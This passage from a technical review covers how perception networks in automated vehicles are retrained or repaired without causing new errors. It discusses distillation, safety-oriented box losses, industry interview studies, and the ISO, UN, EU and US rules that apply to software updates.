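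But the penalty restricts only changes to the network's weights, so it does not guarantee that the network's answers will stay the same and avoid a break. Diffusion Planner had losses even with frozen weights.

Distillation acts on the answers directly. During training, the new version sees each image together with the old version's scores for it and receives a penalty for deviating from them. Plain distillation has an obvious problem in a safety update. If the old version took a crouching child for a traffic cone, the new version would learn to imitate that too. *Positive-Congruent Training* therefore gives more weight to images that the old version got right, a method its developers at Amazon call focal distillation. The objective has the form

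$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big) + w_i\,D\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,f_{\text{old}}(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ measures the difference between the two versions' scores and $w_i$ is larger if the old version classified $x_i$ correctly. For the child, the correct label then dominates. For the thousands of pedestrians that the old version recognised, both terms push towards the same answer.

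Imitation also copies weaknesses that are not yet errors. If the old version only narrowly recognised a pedestrian, a faithful copy will too, and a small deviation can still cause a miss. According to *Positive-Congruent Training*, using several networks together as the reference reduces breaks further without affecting the new model's accuracy, probably because chance errors from individual training runs partly cancel out. If developers use these extra networks only during training, the vehicle's computer does no extra work.

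*Towards regression testing and regression-free update for deep learning systems* (Li, Fan and Liu, 2025) treats "no breaks" as a constraint on training and approximates it by having the new model imitate the old one, with a quadratic penalty. A further technique is meant to keep this imitation from reducing performance. When the update changed only the random seed, this training reduced breaks from 1.53% to 0.69% of images on average.

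A change of seed is the easiest case for imitation, because the new model has nothing new to learn. In a safety update, the new model has to behave differently from the old one on the failures and on everything similar to them, and Li, Fan and Liu describe a trade-off between similarity and performance. They report that their method also worked when the data changed. They used images of handwritten digits, items of clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, so the 0.69% is not an estimate for a detector in a car. A detector with that rate, processing ten images a second, would make new errors on about 250 images per hour of driving.

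None of these studies counts breaks for a detector on road images, and the 2026 counts in *ContinualDrive* are for planners. There are good reasons to use replay and distillation for a perception network, but developers still have to measure how many breaks remain.

### Training boxes to cover the whole pedestrian

Retraining can also change which errors the network avoids. Many detectors output a three-dimensional box for each object, and developers usually judge the box by its overlap with the true one. This measure treats errors in all directions alike. A box placed half a metre too near can have the same overlap as one placed half a metre too far away, but only the second can make the car stop too late.

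Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, start from a simple safety requirement. Seen from the car, the predicted box should cover the whole object, and its near sides should be no farther away than the object's. They score a box by

$$\text{USC} = \frac{\text{Area}(P\cap G)}{\text{Area}(G)} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{3}\frac{d_i^{G}}{\max(d_i^{P},\,d_i^{G})}\right)^{1/3}$$

$P$ and $G$ are the predicted and true boxes as they appear in the camera's view. The distances $d_i$ run from the car to the nearest, leftmost and rightmost corners of each box, seen from above. If a box covers 90% of a pedestrian, and the detector puts all three corners at 12.5 metres when they are 10 metres away, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the detector puts them at 8 metres, the score is 0.9, because the score does not penalise underestimated distances.

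For retraining, they use a related loss based on the volumes of the boxes:

$$L_{\text{safety}} = \lambda\,L_{\text{accuracy}} + (1-\lambda)\left(1 - \frac{\text{Vol}(P\cap G)}{\text{Vol}(G)}\right)$$

The right-hand term is zero when the predicted box contains the whole object. Such a box also reaches at least as close to the car as the object does, so it does not overstate the object's distance. An oversized box would also contain the object, so the loss keeps an ordinary accuracy term that penalises errors in position and size. Liao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.8.

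They fine-tuned PGD, a camera-only detector, on road scenes from the nuScenes collection. The table shows averages over five training sessions. The overall detection score combines missed objects, false detections and errors in the boxes. All scores are out of 100.

| | Overall detection score | Mean USC | USC, pedestrians | USC, cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original detector** | 50.76 | 75.35 | 72.8 | 81.1 |
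| **Fine-tuned with the accuracy loss** | 50.68 | 75.69 | 72.9 | 80.4 |
| **Fine-tuned with the safety loss** | 50.88 | 78.54 | 73.2 | 81.3 |

Making the boxes safer did not worsen overall detection. The mean USC rose by 3.2 points, but the score rose by only 0.4 for pedestrians and by 0.2 each for cars and trucks. Nearly all of the gain must therefore come from other classes, for which Liao and colleagues give no separate results. They concede that the improvement might be marginal. They do not count breaks, and USC scores only boxes that match a real object, so it cannot show when the new version misses a pedestrian completely.

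To test whether the score matters for driving, they ran each of the twelve original and fine-tuned detectors 100 times in a simulated car park, where a pedestrian crosses in front of a car with automatic braking. Mean USC had a correlation of 0.81 with the collision rate, about the same as the overall detection score. The average of the two scores reached 0.93, which makes sense because a collision can result from a badly placed box or a missing one. Ten of the detectors were fine-tuned versions of the other two, though, so the correlation might be weaker among detectors that differ more. Esen and Liao (2023), in *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, also applied the loss in a simulated parking system.

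In *EC-IoU*, a later paper from the same group, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) use a loss that gives more weight in the overlap to the parts of an object nearest to the car. For another car, 4 metres long and centred 10 metres ahead, the near end at 8 metres has a weight of 10/8, or 1.25, and the far end 10/12, or 0.83. They fine-tuned PGD with this loss on another collection of road scenes, KITTI, and report the best of ten runs. Average precision, measured with the weighted overlap, rose from 7.23 to 10.07 over all classes and from 14.48 to 18.45 for cars, but fell from 5.59 to 5.26 for pedestrians.

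The safety update slightly lowered the detector's safety score for pedestrians, the people most at risk. Liao and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the training data contain 28,742 cars but only 4,487 pedestrians. They suggest adding weights for particular classes or distances. The new loss was probably not the main cause, since fine-tuning with the ordinary overlap lowered the pedestrian score even further, to 4.45.

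### Retraining or weight-level repair

Retraining needs more data than repair with Arachne. HUDD used between 160 and 1,615 newly labelled images per network, along with the entire old training set. Arachne needs only the failing inputs and a sample of inputs that the network gets right. The difference matters if a supplier delivers a network without its training data.

Computing time is a weaker reason to prefer one or the other. HUDD's grouping step took 40 minutes to 14 hours. Selecting the images and retraining then took from about three and a half minutes for the smallest data set to ten hours for the largest. One fine-tuning session with the USC loss took two hours on a single graphics processor. Arachne's 19 minutes on CIFAR-10 fall within the same range. When Yue tried a simplified version of DeepRepair, which trains on images altered to resemble the failures, it used about 30 times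 as much processor time as ordinary fine-tuning and did not outperform it.

With weight-level repair, engineers know exactly which weights have changed, but this doesn't necessarily give them more control over the network's answers than retraining does, because changing a few weights can change many answers. In the comparison by You and colleagues, the two approaches caused new errors on similar numbers of test images. Engineers can control retraining by choosing which old examples to replay and how strongly to make the new network imitate the old one. Retraining does make old proofs harder to reuse, unless engineers keep some layers fixed, as Cheng and Yan did.

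The methods differ most in what they can correct. The head-position network had trained on only six simulated faces and was right about a new face 44% of the time. Retraining it with HUDD on images of two more faces raised this to 68%. The old weights held little information about how faces vary, and a search that changes a few dozen of them cannot supply it. Weight search is more likely to work when the network already recognises both classes but draws the boundary between them in the wrong place, as in the confusion of cats and dogs that Arachne repaired. Grouping the failures can show engineers which problem they have before they choose a method.

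## What companies report and require

A company that updates a perception network also has to satisfy customers, suppliers and safety assessors. The main published sources on how companies do this are one repair trial, one simulated parking system, several interview studies and a few descriptions of release processes. None of them reports how many previously correct results became wrong after a perception network was updated in vehicles on the road, so they are better evidence of what companies want than of what they achieve.

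### Fujitsu's attempt to repair without breaks

Many customers who buy a system with a neural network are not IT specialists. They expect an update to work like a fix to ordinary software, which corrects the fault and leaves everything else unchanged. Nakagawa and colleagues distinguish two versions of this demand. The weaker version requires that overall accuracy not fall. The stricter one requires that, within the group of images under repair, the updated network still get right every image the old one got right. Some customers and products need only the weaker version, while others need both.

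The team tested whether a simplified version of NeuRecover could meet these demands. Their network sorted pictures of cars into seven classes. Fujitsu had collected the 10,186 pictures for security applications, not driving. To imitate an update during operation, the team split the pictures into training, validation, repair and test sets. They took the errors to correct from the repair set and the correct answers to preserve from the training set.

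The trial had three repair targets: partly hidden cars, cars seen from the front or back, and front and back views after a change in the data. For the last target, the team made these views rare in training and common in the repair set to mimic a change in the scene in front of the camera. They adjusted the search by hand, tried 66 combinations of settings and ran each one ten times.

Overall accuracy held up for all three targets. For front and back views, some settings also caused no breaks in the target group, but accuracy rose only slightly, and even less when the data had changed. For partly hidden cars, no tested setting avoided breaks. The suggested reason this target is harder is that an obstacle can hide any part of a car and any amount of it.

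When Nakagawa and colleagues required the search to avoid every break on both the training and the test images, it typically corrected one image or none, and in some runs the weights hardly changed. Letting the search change fewer weights did not always reduce breaks. For the changed data, letting it change 32 weights caused fewer breaks than 16, 53 or 76.

Chance may have contributed to the results without breaks, since these are highlighted as the best of many settings. The test was also small for a safety claim. Even an update that caused no breaks on 10,186 images would be shown, with 95% confidence, only to break fewer than about one image in 3,400. A vehicle camera that takes ten images a second records 3,400 images in under six minutes.

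The trial's more lasting contribution is its account of what customers and operators need. Some customers want a repair to cause no breaks in a class they specify. Nakagawa and colleagues consider it inherently difficult to prevent breaks on unseen images, but say customers may still need assurance that at least the known problems are solved. Some users would prioritize particular cases, including rare ones that are hard to repair. A repair method may also have to work without a record of the training process, as it had to at Fujitsu.

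Ishikawa (2023), a co-author of the Fujitsu study, argues in *要求に応じ信頼できるAIを仕立て上げるための"Engineerable AI"技術* ("'Engineerable AI' techniques for tailoring trustworthy AI to requirements") that an average target such as "at least 85% correct" cannot make a system safe, and that an update should not cause new errors in important cases. This demand is easier to meet than one for no new errors at all, but someone has to decide which cases are important.

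### DENSO's parking system and the unknown animals

For the European project FOCETA, Esen and Liao of DENSO developed an automated valet parking system and tested it in simulation. The driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone, and the car drives itself to a parking bay. The operational design domain limits the speed to 2.8 metres per second (10 km/h) and requires lanes that are free of snow and ice and at least 3 metres wide, or 5 metres with two-way traffic. The safety goal is that the car never collides with a pedestrian while the car is moving.

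Esen and Liao derive requirements for each component from this goal. For pedestrians within a set safety distance, the detector must report the right position, within a small tolerance, the right speed and a large enough box. If a pedestrian is that close and a collision is near, the car must brake at 7 metres per second squared or more. At that rate, the car stops from top speed about 0.6 metres after the brakes act. Another requirement limits the time for one cycle of sensing, planning and acting.

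Such requirements suit updates better than an average precision target, because engineers can test a new detector on exactly the pedestrians that matter. However, the published version uses symbols instead of numbers for the safety distance, position tolerance and cycle time, so outsiders cannot tell whether a particular update would pass.

The system also has a runtime monitor, FuzzOD, which estimates depth and motion from the camera images and compares them with the detector's output. If they don't match, FuzzOD raises the estimated risk. When Esen and Liao placed unknown objects such as animals in the simulated car park, the detector usually failed to recognise them because its training data contained none. The monitor raised the risk level and signalled another component to stop the car.

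The paper then describes how engineers could collect images containing animals and retrain the detector, so that the next generation of the product could recognise animals. It reports no results for this step.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the detector with the safety loss | Carried out on simulated images, with fewer unsafe boxes than the ordinary loss gave |
| Flagging unknown animals and stopping the car | Carried out in simulation |
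| Revising requirements and the operational design domain after tests | Reported as done, without results |
| Collecting animal images and retraining | Proposed |
| Checking that the retrained detector still finds pedestrians | Not described |

The FOCETA project combined fifteen tools for analysis, testing and monitoring in one parking scenario, but the example that would have tested a safety update of the network from start to finish stopped before the retraining. The official project report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, could give a different impression, because it says that FOCETA's methodology allows updates of learned components when new scenarios appear and that the parking case highlights three workflows for continuous engineering.

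Relying on a monitor is also safer in a car park than on a motorway, where stopping for an unrecognised object can itself cause a crash. In a car park, the car can stop within a metre or so and wait, so engineers have time to prepare an update.

### What one change sets off at a carmaker

Companies that sell phone apps can release a change, watch how it performs and release another within days. *An Industrial Experience Report about Challenges from Continuous Monitoring, Improvement, and Deployment* (Nouri, Berger and Törner, 2022) examines what prevents carmakers from doing the same with automated driving. Nouri and Törner work at Volvo Cars. The team interviewed eight practitioners from its own network, including a verification engineer, a function developer and a product manager, and compared their answers with standards and other literature.

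Before any change, engineers carry out an impact analysis to find which other parts of the system it affects. They may then skip any safety work they can justify skipping, but must repeat the rest. The interviewees described the analysis as slow and expensive. If the change affects what the function does or where it operates, engineers may also have to revise the hazard analysis, which takes several weeks to months. Even a slight change to the speed range can require this. Retraining a detector to do the same job on the same roads should avoid that delay, but extending the system to night driving would not.

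The manufacturer also has to verify that the new component does not disturb the unchanged ones. Nouri and colleagues call this repeated verification and validation the main challenge. They consider it especially difficult for learned components, partly because it is hard to reproduce the scenario behind an error and to know how closely a simulation matches the real vehicle. A change can also create a problem in another area, for example when a new security mechanism violates a safety requirement.

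The vehicle's sensors and computer are difficult or impossible to upgrade, and replacing them requires a workshop visit. If a company raises the system's maximum speed, the old sensors may not detect objects far enough away and the old processor may be too slow. Carmakers must avoid releasing a feature that works only partly on older vehicles if it affects safety, whereas app developers can do this with old phones.

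The company has to keep its safety case up to date. This is harder when the evidence is spread across several software tools and the argument is written in ordinary prose, because engineers then have to find by hand every claim that depended on the old network.

Companies reduce the work of impact analysis by covering several changes in one analysis. If each analysis takes a month regardless of how many changes it covers, a company can release 12 changes a year by analysing them one at a time, or 48 by analysing them in groups of four. But with grouping, a finished safety repair may have to wait for three unrelated changes, and if the new version breaks something, it is harder to tell which change was responsible.

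Three years later, *AI-enabled DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, 2025) lists eleven challenges instead of nine. The additions include certification, tooling and the separation between safety work and software work. Nouri also presents a series of language-model prompts that drafts the hazard analysis for experts to review. If this works well, the weeks-to-months figure may become outdated.

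Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 16 people from carmakers, suppliers and research institutes between March and June 2025 for *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026). They conclude that networks, sensors and rules change faster than companies update their requirements and tests, which leaves a backlog of validation work. They recommend that companies keep a register of everything they still need to revalidate. Their evidence for the backlog is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the quotations they print mostly describe changing technology rather than specific checks that a company postponed.

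### Test data that has to stay separate

An update can look better than it is if the new training data overlap with the test data. For *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers at an unnamed carmaker about this problem. Three of the five researchers work at Volvo Cars.

All six interviewees who prepared data, trained networks or tested them had encountered the problem, either at work or in earlier projects. One had pooled images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. At ten images a second per camera, 91% of the validation images in such a split have a near-copy in the training set, taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. Another engineer found that the training and validation sets contained recordings of the same place from different driving directions. Results that seemed too good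 were a typical warning sign, particularly in situations with little training data.

Updates make the problem worse because developers add data each time. One interviewee said that constantly re-splitting the data leaves no valid test set. If developers return 1,000 old test images to the pool and again assign 70% of the pool to training, about 700 of those images end up in training. The new version will probably get those right, so a comparison on the old test set would undercount the images that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.

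The engineers' remedies were a fixed test set recorded in different places from the training data, version control for datasets, and a similarity check before adding new images. Babu and colleagues found that prevention depended more on experience than on formal rules. The interviewees said they had caught the cases from their work during feasibility studies or pilots, long before production. That is reassuring, but the study could include only cases that someone had noticed.

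### BMW and Waymo: judging the remaining risk

BMW's first Level 3 system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) explain the method that supported the system's release. They argue that ISO 26262's principle of resolving every identified error does not suit perception. If the system must locate every pedestrian up to 50 metres away to within one metre, intensive testing will always find violations, which engineers can make rarer but cannot eliminate.

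BMW's method therefore estimates the risk that remains. In a simplified example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times. To allow for the limited data, the method adds one to each number of misses and two to the number of encounters, which gives miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

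$$p_1p_2(1-p_3) + p_1(1-p_2)p_3 + (1-p_1)p_2p_3 + p_1p_2p_3 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

The first three terms cover a miss by exactly two sensors, and the last covers a miss by all three. A test of the whole car would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many.

This could also reduce the work after an update. Suppose a new network for the second sensor misses five pedestrians instead of one. Its miss probability becomes 6/1002, and the result for the car rises to about $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$. Engineers would have to repeat the 1,000 encounters only for that sensor, but they would also have to check that its errors are still independent of the other sensors' errors. If a new camera network missed the same pedestrians as the lidar, this estimate would be far too low.

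Werling and colleagues also show that changing the network may not be the best response to a risk. In another example, which uses illustrative numbers, vehicles move into the car's lane from congested traffic in the next lane, and the estimated injury risk is about ten times the permitted total. The collisions happen partly because the sensor software waits for a detection to persist before it reacts. Removing this delay would cause too much false braking, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane. This avoids retraining the network, which might break something else.

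They warn that reducing the risk in one critical situation can increase the risk of false reactions during the whole drive, so the aim is to lower the total risk across all situations. Reducing the risk by 10% in the most dangerous situation can matter more than reducing it by 90% in a harmless one.

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also bases its decision to deploy on remaining risk. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's readiness review as an assessment of the risk of a new deployment. Waymo uses twelve criteria for this assessment and says the industry has no consensus on how to show that a system is ready (Waymo, 2025).

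### The requirements and who raised them

Some of these demands are older than the current systems. For *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) held six workshops with Swedish automotive companies and, in 2017, surveyed 49 practitioners, 20 of them from the automotive industry. Of the 49, 29 rated robustness as extremely important, and only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared to test safety-critical machine learning. The workshop participants wanted tools for managing a network throughout its life, because existing tools were designed for readable source code. They also asked whether images recorded from a car could train a network for a truck, whose camera sits higher.

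These results are only indirect evidence about updates, because Borg and colleagues mostly discussed networks that do not change after release. Some of the opinions may also be out of date. The respondents considered simulated tests the most promising approach and probabilistic methods the least promising, but BMW later built its safety argument on a combination of the two.

Fraunhofer IKS's *AutoDevSafeOps* describes a German research project that ran from October 2022 to September 2025, with Bosch and TTTech Auto among the partners. The project aimed to make over-the-air updates of individual modules safe, and it focused mostly on the boundaries between suppliers. Contracts state what each component guarantees, runtime monitors check those guarantees, and supply-chain documentation records where software came from and whether anyone has altered it. The partners tried the concepts in simulation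 and in real vehicles, but the project description includes no figures for how well they worked.

| Requirement | Who raised it | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| **No breaks in named classes** | Fujitsu's customers, according to Nakagawa and colleagues | A condition for some users and products, with very few repairs when met |
| **Traceability** of requirements, data, network versions and tests | Nouri and colleagues, Saeeda and Abraham, Babu and colleagues, Fraunhofer IKS; one survey respondent in Borg and colleagues | The most widely shared demand, which Nouri and colleagues treat as essential to the safety case |
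| **Limited re-verification** | Nouri and colleagues | A strong wish, but engineers must justify whatever they leave out |
| **Updates across supplier boundaries** | Fraunhofer IKS, Saeeda and Abraham | A project goal and a general concern, with few concrete cases |
| **Data access**, including separate test data | Babu and colleagues, Borg and colleagues; for missing training records, Nakagawa and colleagues | Firm among machine-learning engineers at one carmaker, less specific elsewhere |
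| **Compute limits** | Nouri and colleagues, Esen and Liao | A hard limit for vehicles already sold |
| **Short time to release** | Nouri and colleagues | A strong commercial wish that gives way to safety work |

Most of this evidence comes from Sweden, Germany and Japan, and several studies recruited participants through the researchers' own contacts. The table therefore shows which concerns recur, but it doesn't show what share of the industry has them.

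### Where the requirements conflict

Companies disagree most sharply about whether an update may introduce regressions. Some of Fujitsu's customers want none in a named class. A machine-learning engineer at Cruise, a robotaxi company, told Saeeda and Abraham that a regression must be "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". A solution architect at Volvo described measuring accuracy in every scenario and using the worst result.

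If an update corrected 40 missed pedestrians directly ahead of the car but caused ten new misses at the far side of the road, Fujitsu's strictest customers would reject it. The Cruise engineer could accept it because the pedestrians ahead are in more danger, and BMW's method would probably favour it for the same reason. Under the Volvo architect's rule, the decision would depend on whether the ten new misses made the far side the worst scenario. An update that one company releases could fail another's test, even if both measured the same behaviour.

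These positions differ partly because the products have different uses. A security camera customer can keep the old version if a repair breaks something, and may lose little by waiting. For a company whose vehicles keep missing pedestrians ahead, waiting is risky as well as updating. But the Cruise engineer's rule works only if the company decides in advance what counts as more important. One of the problems Saeeda and Abraham found was unclear policies for handling regressions.

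Checking an update thoroughly takes time, but a company can reduce the danger before the update is ready. Werling and colleagues give the example of a team that works around the clock to examine every emergency manoeuvre in BMW's customer fleet. If incidents cluster on a stretch of road, fixed criteria require the company to switch the system off there at once. This protects people while engineers work on a repair, although drivers lose the function on that road.

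Testing every version of a network on the same set makes the versions comparable, but the set becomes less representative as roads change. Developers cannot use a set recorded before electric scooters appeared to check whether a new network recognises their riders. They can keep the old set and add a second one for new situations, but this means more labelling and testing with every update.

The vehicle's computing hardware is fixed, which limits how much protection engineers can add. Participants in workshops run by Borg and colleagues favoured a "safety cage", which monitors the network's input and switches to conventional software when the input looks unfamiliar. Both the monitor and the conventional software need processing time, as would a larger network or a second one running in parallel. If the computer has little spare processing time, engineers may have to choose between these measures.

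Contracts between components also work only if the components can be separated. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), 21 practitioners at one company ranked their problems in testing automated driving. The top two both concerned end-to-end systems, in which learned software handles everything from sensor data to driving. Such a system may have no list of objects between perception and planning. A supplier then has no obvious place to define what its perception network must deliver, and could not easily replace that network without retesting the rest of the system.

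## What standards and approval rules require after a change

An update that meets a company's own rules must still comply with industry-wide standards and laws. This section uses the example of a hypothetical car with automated valet parking, sold in the EU. Its perception network fails to detect people crouching behind an open boot, so engineers retrain it on images of such scenes. The sensors, planner and operational design domain stay the same.

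The ISO and UL standards that apply to this change are voluntary. Companies follow them because customers require them in contracts and because authorities and courts may accept them as evidence of good practice. Approval rules are law, and a manufacturer that breaks them can lose the right to sell the car. The standards and the approval rules overlap in content. For example, the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* as the closest standard to the UN's legal rules on software updates.

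### What the voluntary standards require

Under ISO 26262, a change begins with a written request that identifies the version to be changed, the exact change and the reason for it. After the impact analysis, authorised staff decide whether to go ahead. The company also needs a regression strategy, which sets out how much of its testing it will repeat. With ordinary code, engineers can justify repeating only some tests by showing that the changed function is not connected to the others. They can hardly show this for a network whose classes share weights, so the cautious choice is to repeat all the perception tests.

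The computer in this car was not malfunctioning when it missed the crouching person, so the hazard itself comes under ISO 21448. Encountering a crouching person is now a known hazardous scenario, and engineers have to show that the new version handles it. They also have to look for unlisted hazardous scenarios, including any that the retraining has created. After release, the company needs a procedure for assessing the results of its field monitoring.

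ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which needs less agreement among ISO's members than a full standard. For this update, its main addition is that a data set has its own safety requirements and its own cycle of design, collection, checking and maintenance. Engineers therefore have to show both that the network improved and that the new training images meet those requirements.

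ISO 24089 covers the delivery of the new version. The company has to check that the update package suits the hardware in each target vehicle, plan the update campaign, and prepare for failed installations. The standard doesn't cover development of the driving function, so a company could comply with it and still deliver a network that misses more pedestrians than the old version did.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety case. After each change, engineers must find and update the claims and evidence it affects. They also track safety performance indicators, measurements tied to particular claims. For example, if a claim is that the car misses at most one crouching person in 1,000 encounters and field data show five, the claim is false and the company must respond, even if nobody has been hurt.

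### UN Regulation 156 on software updates

Where type approval applies, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) extends this principle to software that changes after the sale. (UNECE is the UN Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle regulations also apply in countries such as Japan.)

The approval authority first assesses the manufacturer's update management system, which is its procedures for identifying, checking, recording and delivering updates. If these comply, the authority issues a certificate. *Software updates*, published by the Dutch approval authority RDW, states that the certificate is valid for at most three years and that RDW can change or withdraw it sooner. Once certified, the manufacturer can apply for approval of the vehicle type. From then on, its own staff assess each update, and they do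 not need the authority's permission to release it if they conclude that it does not affect any approval.

They have to assess whether the update changes entries in the information package filed with the authority, whether the old test results still cover the changed vehicle, and whether any changed function affects the type approval. For the valet parking car, the third check is easy because the car does the same job as before. The second is harder because all the old perception results came from the old weights. A strict reader could conclude that none of them covers the new version, while a lenient reader could say that they still do if the new version passes the same tests. The regulation has no rule for choosing between these readings.

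UN texts on AI favour a strict approach to updates. A summary on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, describes retraining as producing a new system version that needs renewed verification, validation and assessment, followed by a controlled update under Regulation 156. Earlier UN draft guidance, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommended that AI updates not "significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification". Whether an update needs renewed certification under that guidance therefore depends on what counts as significant, and the summary gives no measure for this.

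If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. EU law provides for a revision when the file changes but no test needs repeating, and for an extension when more tests are needed or the certificate must change. A change too large for an extension requires a new approval, so it matters which vehicles count as the same type. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the law on fully automated vehicles, covers valet parking. It treats vehicles as one type if they do not differ in essential aspects, such as the characteristics and design of the driving system. Replacing the cameras with lidar would probably create a new type. Retraining a network without changing its structure probably would not, although the definition does not make this clear.

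For each update, the manufacturer must record its purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those have type approval, and whether anyone sought approval for the update. The record must also confirm that the update passed verification and validation. A bad update can then be traced later, but the manufacturer sets the criteria for passing.

A software identification number links the approved software to its approval. Under the definition in a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer chooses the number, which identifies the software relevant to one UN regulation. The manufacturer must change it when an update leads to an extension or a new approval. If the retrained network needs neither, two cars can have the same number while running different weights, and an inspector would have to consult the manufacturer's internal version records to tell them apart.

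### The rules for automated driving systems in late 2026

Regulation 156 covers how updates are managed. Two newer UN instruments cover how well an automated vehicle has to drive. The UN's vehicle forum adopted both on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is a regulation for countries that use type approval, and the other is a global technical regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States.

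Neither the draft type-approval regulation nor the global technical regulation binds carmakers directly yet. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) announced that the type-approval text, draft Regulation 185, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months. It can therefore enter into force no earlier than the end of January 2027, and countries that object will not have to apply it. The global technical regulation, now number 26, depends on national action. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of such a text, and must give its reasons in writing if it finds that it cannot.

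Both texts rely less on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. In a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that they depend more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and in-service monitoring and reporting than on strict pass/fail criteria. For a retrained network, the authority would therefore mainly examine whether the safety case still holds.

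According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most cars sold in the United States, the January draft would require manufacturers to send periodic reports as well as reports of individual "occurrences". The thresholds for an occurrence include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow truck. The Alliance considers these too broad, because someone who buys a bandage might count as injured. They may also be too narrow to detect bad updates, because a new version that starts failing to detect crouching people would reach neither threshold if the car happened not to hit any of them.

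The rules on modifications are less settled. The Alliance complained that the draft did not make clear how a manufacturer could change the operational design domain after certification, and it wanted to allow small adjustments without full recertification. In May 2026, the experts' list of future work still included "system updates and thresholds", according to GlobalAutoRegs. They also plan at least two rounds of amendments to both texts, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to another GlobalAutoRegs summary. Japan's consultation on end-to-end driving systems included retraining as a topic. The common view, according to the GlobalAutoRegs summary, is that the existing framework generally works for such systems and that they need no special treatment.

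### Self-certification and recall in the United States

If the same car were on sale in the United States, no authority would have to approve it or its new network. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles' compliance with federal safety standards. None of those standards sets a minimum performance for an automated car's perception. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) invited comments on how to define and assess that performance objectively. In a January 2025 passage quoted by the Alliance, NHTSA still considered that the necessary data, methods and metrics did not exist.

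A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to notify NHTSA within five working days, inform the owners and repair the vehicles free of charge. This is a recall, even if the repair is an over-the-air update. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. A company that retrains its network because the old version endangered crouching people may therefore have to declare a recall rather than treat the update as routine maintenance. If the new version creates a different safety defect, the company has to recall the cars again.

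(Type approval does not replace this duty, since EU law also obliges manufacturers to correct vehicles that pose a serious risk. It adds a check beforehand.)

The Alliance opposes a similar check in the United States. It argues that NHTSA has no legal power to review safety cases before deployment, that no country has the technical capacity to review them in the depth proposed, and that the draft sets no deadline for a decision. It also warns that heavy documentation can freeze specifications and slow improvements. If review delays a safety repair, the old network keeps failing to detect people in the meantime. But without a prior check, a crash may be the first outside evidence that an update has made things worse. The Alliance speaks for companies that would bear the cost of review, and it gives no figures for the delays it expects.

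### No limit on regression

None of these texts limits how many breaks an update may cause or how much accuracy it may lose. They also compare the new version with something other than the old version.

| Text | What the new version is measured against |
|---|---|
| **ISO 21448** | An acceptance criterion that the company chooses and justifies |
| **UL 4600** | The claims in the company's own safety case |
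| **UN Regulation 156** | The company's own verification and validation |
| **EU Regulation 2022/1426** (as issued in 2022) | The overall risk of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations |
| **UN global regulation** (January 2026 draft) | A "competent and careful human driver", with no unreasonable risk |
| **US recall law** | Absence of a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety |

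Suppose that, over the same distance in car parks, human drivers injure ten people, the old version injures four and the new version injures seven. The new version would still satisfy the EU definition of acceptable risk, even though it is much worse than the one it replaces. The word "overall" in that definition also allows harms to offset each other, so a version that hits more children on scooters but fewer crouching adults could pass if the total fell.

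There are reasons not to set a limit on breaks. Nearly every repair method that worked in the experiments also caused breaks, so banning breaks would have blocked most repairs. A fixed percentage limit would ignore how serious each break is. According to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the UN text uses the safety case instead of a single performance threshold.

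The human benchmark is hard to apply, however. The Alliance objects that the draft does not define how well a careful driver performs or how to show that a system matches that performance. It would prefer to use the absence of unreasonable risk as the standard, but that sets no numerical limit either. In practice, the company proposes the limit in its safety case, and the authority, where there is one, decides whether to accept it.

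### A safety case that outlasts the network

If engineers had to write a new safety case for every version of a network, frequent updates would be very expensive. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) designed a safety case that engineers could mostly reuse. It separates the perception task, such as detecting and locating nearby vehicles, from the network that performs it, and most of its claims concern the task.

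The argument starts from the hazards in the system's hazard analysis. For each hazard $i$, it limits the probability that a perception error leads to a crash by multiplying three bounds:

$$\gamma_i = \gamma_{i,\text{crash}} \times \gamma_{i,\text{error}} \times \gamma_{i,\text{situation}}$$

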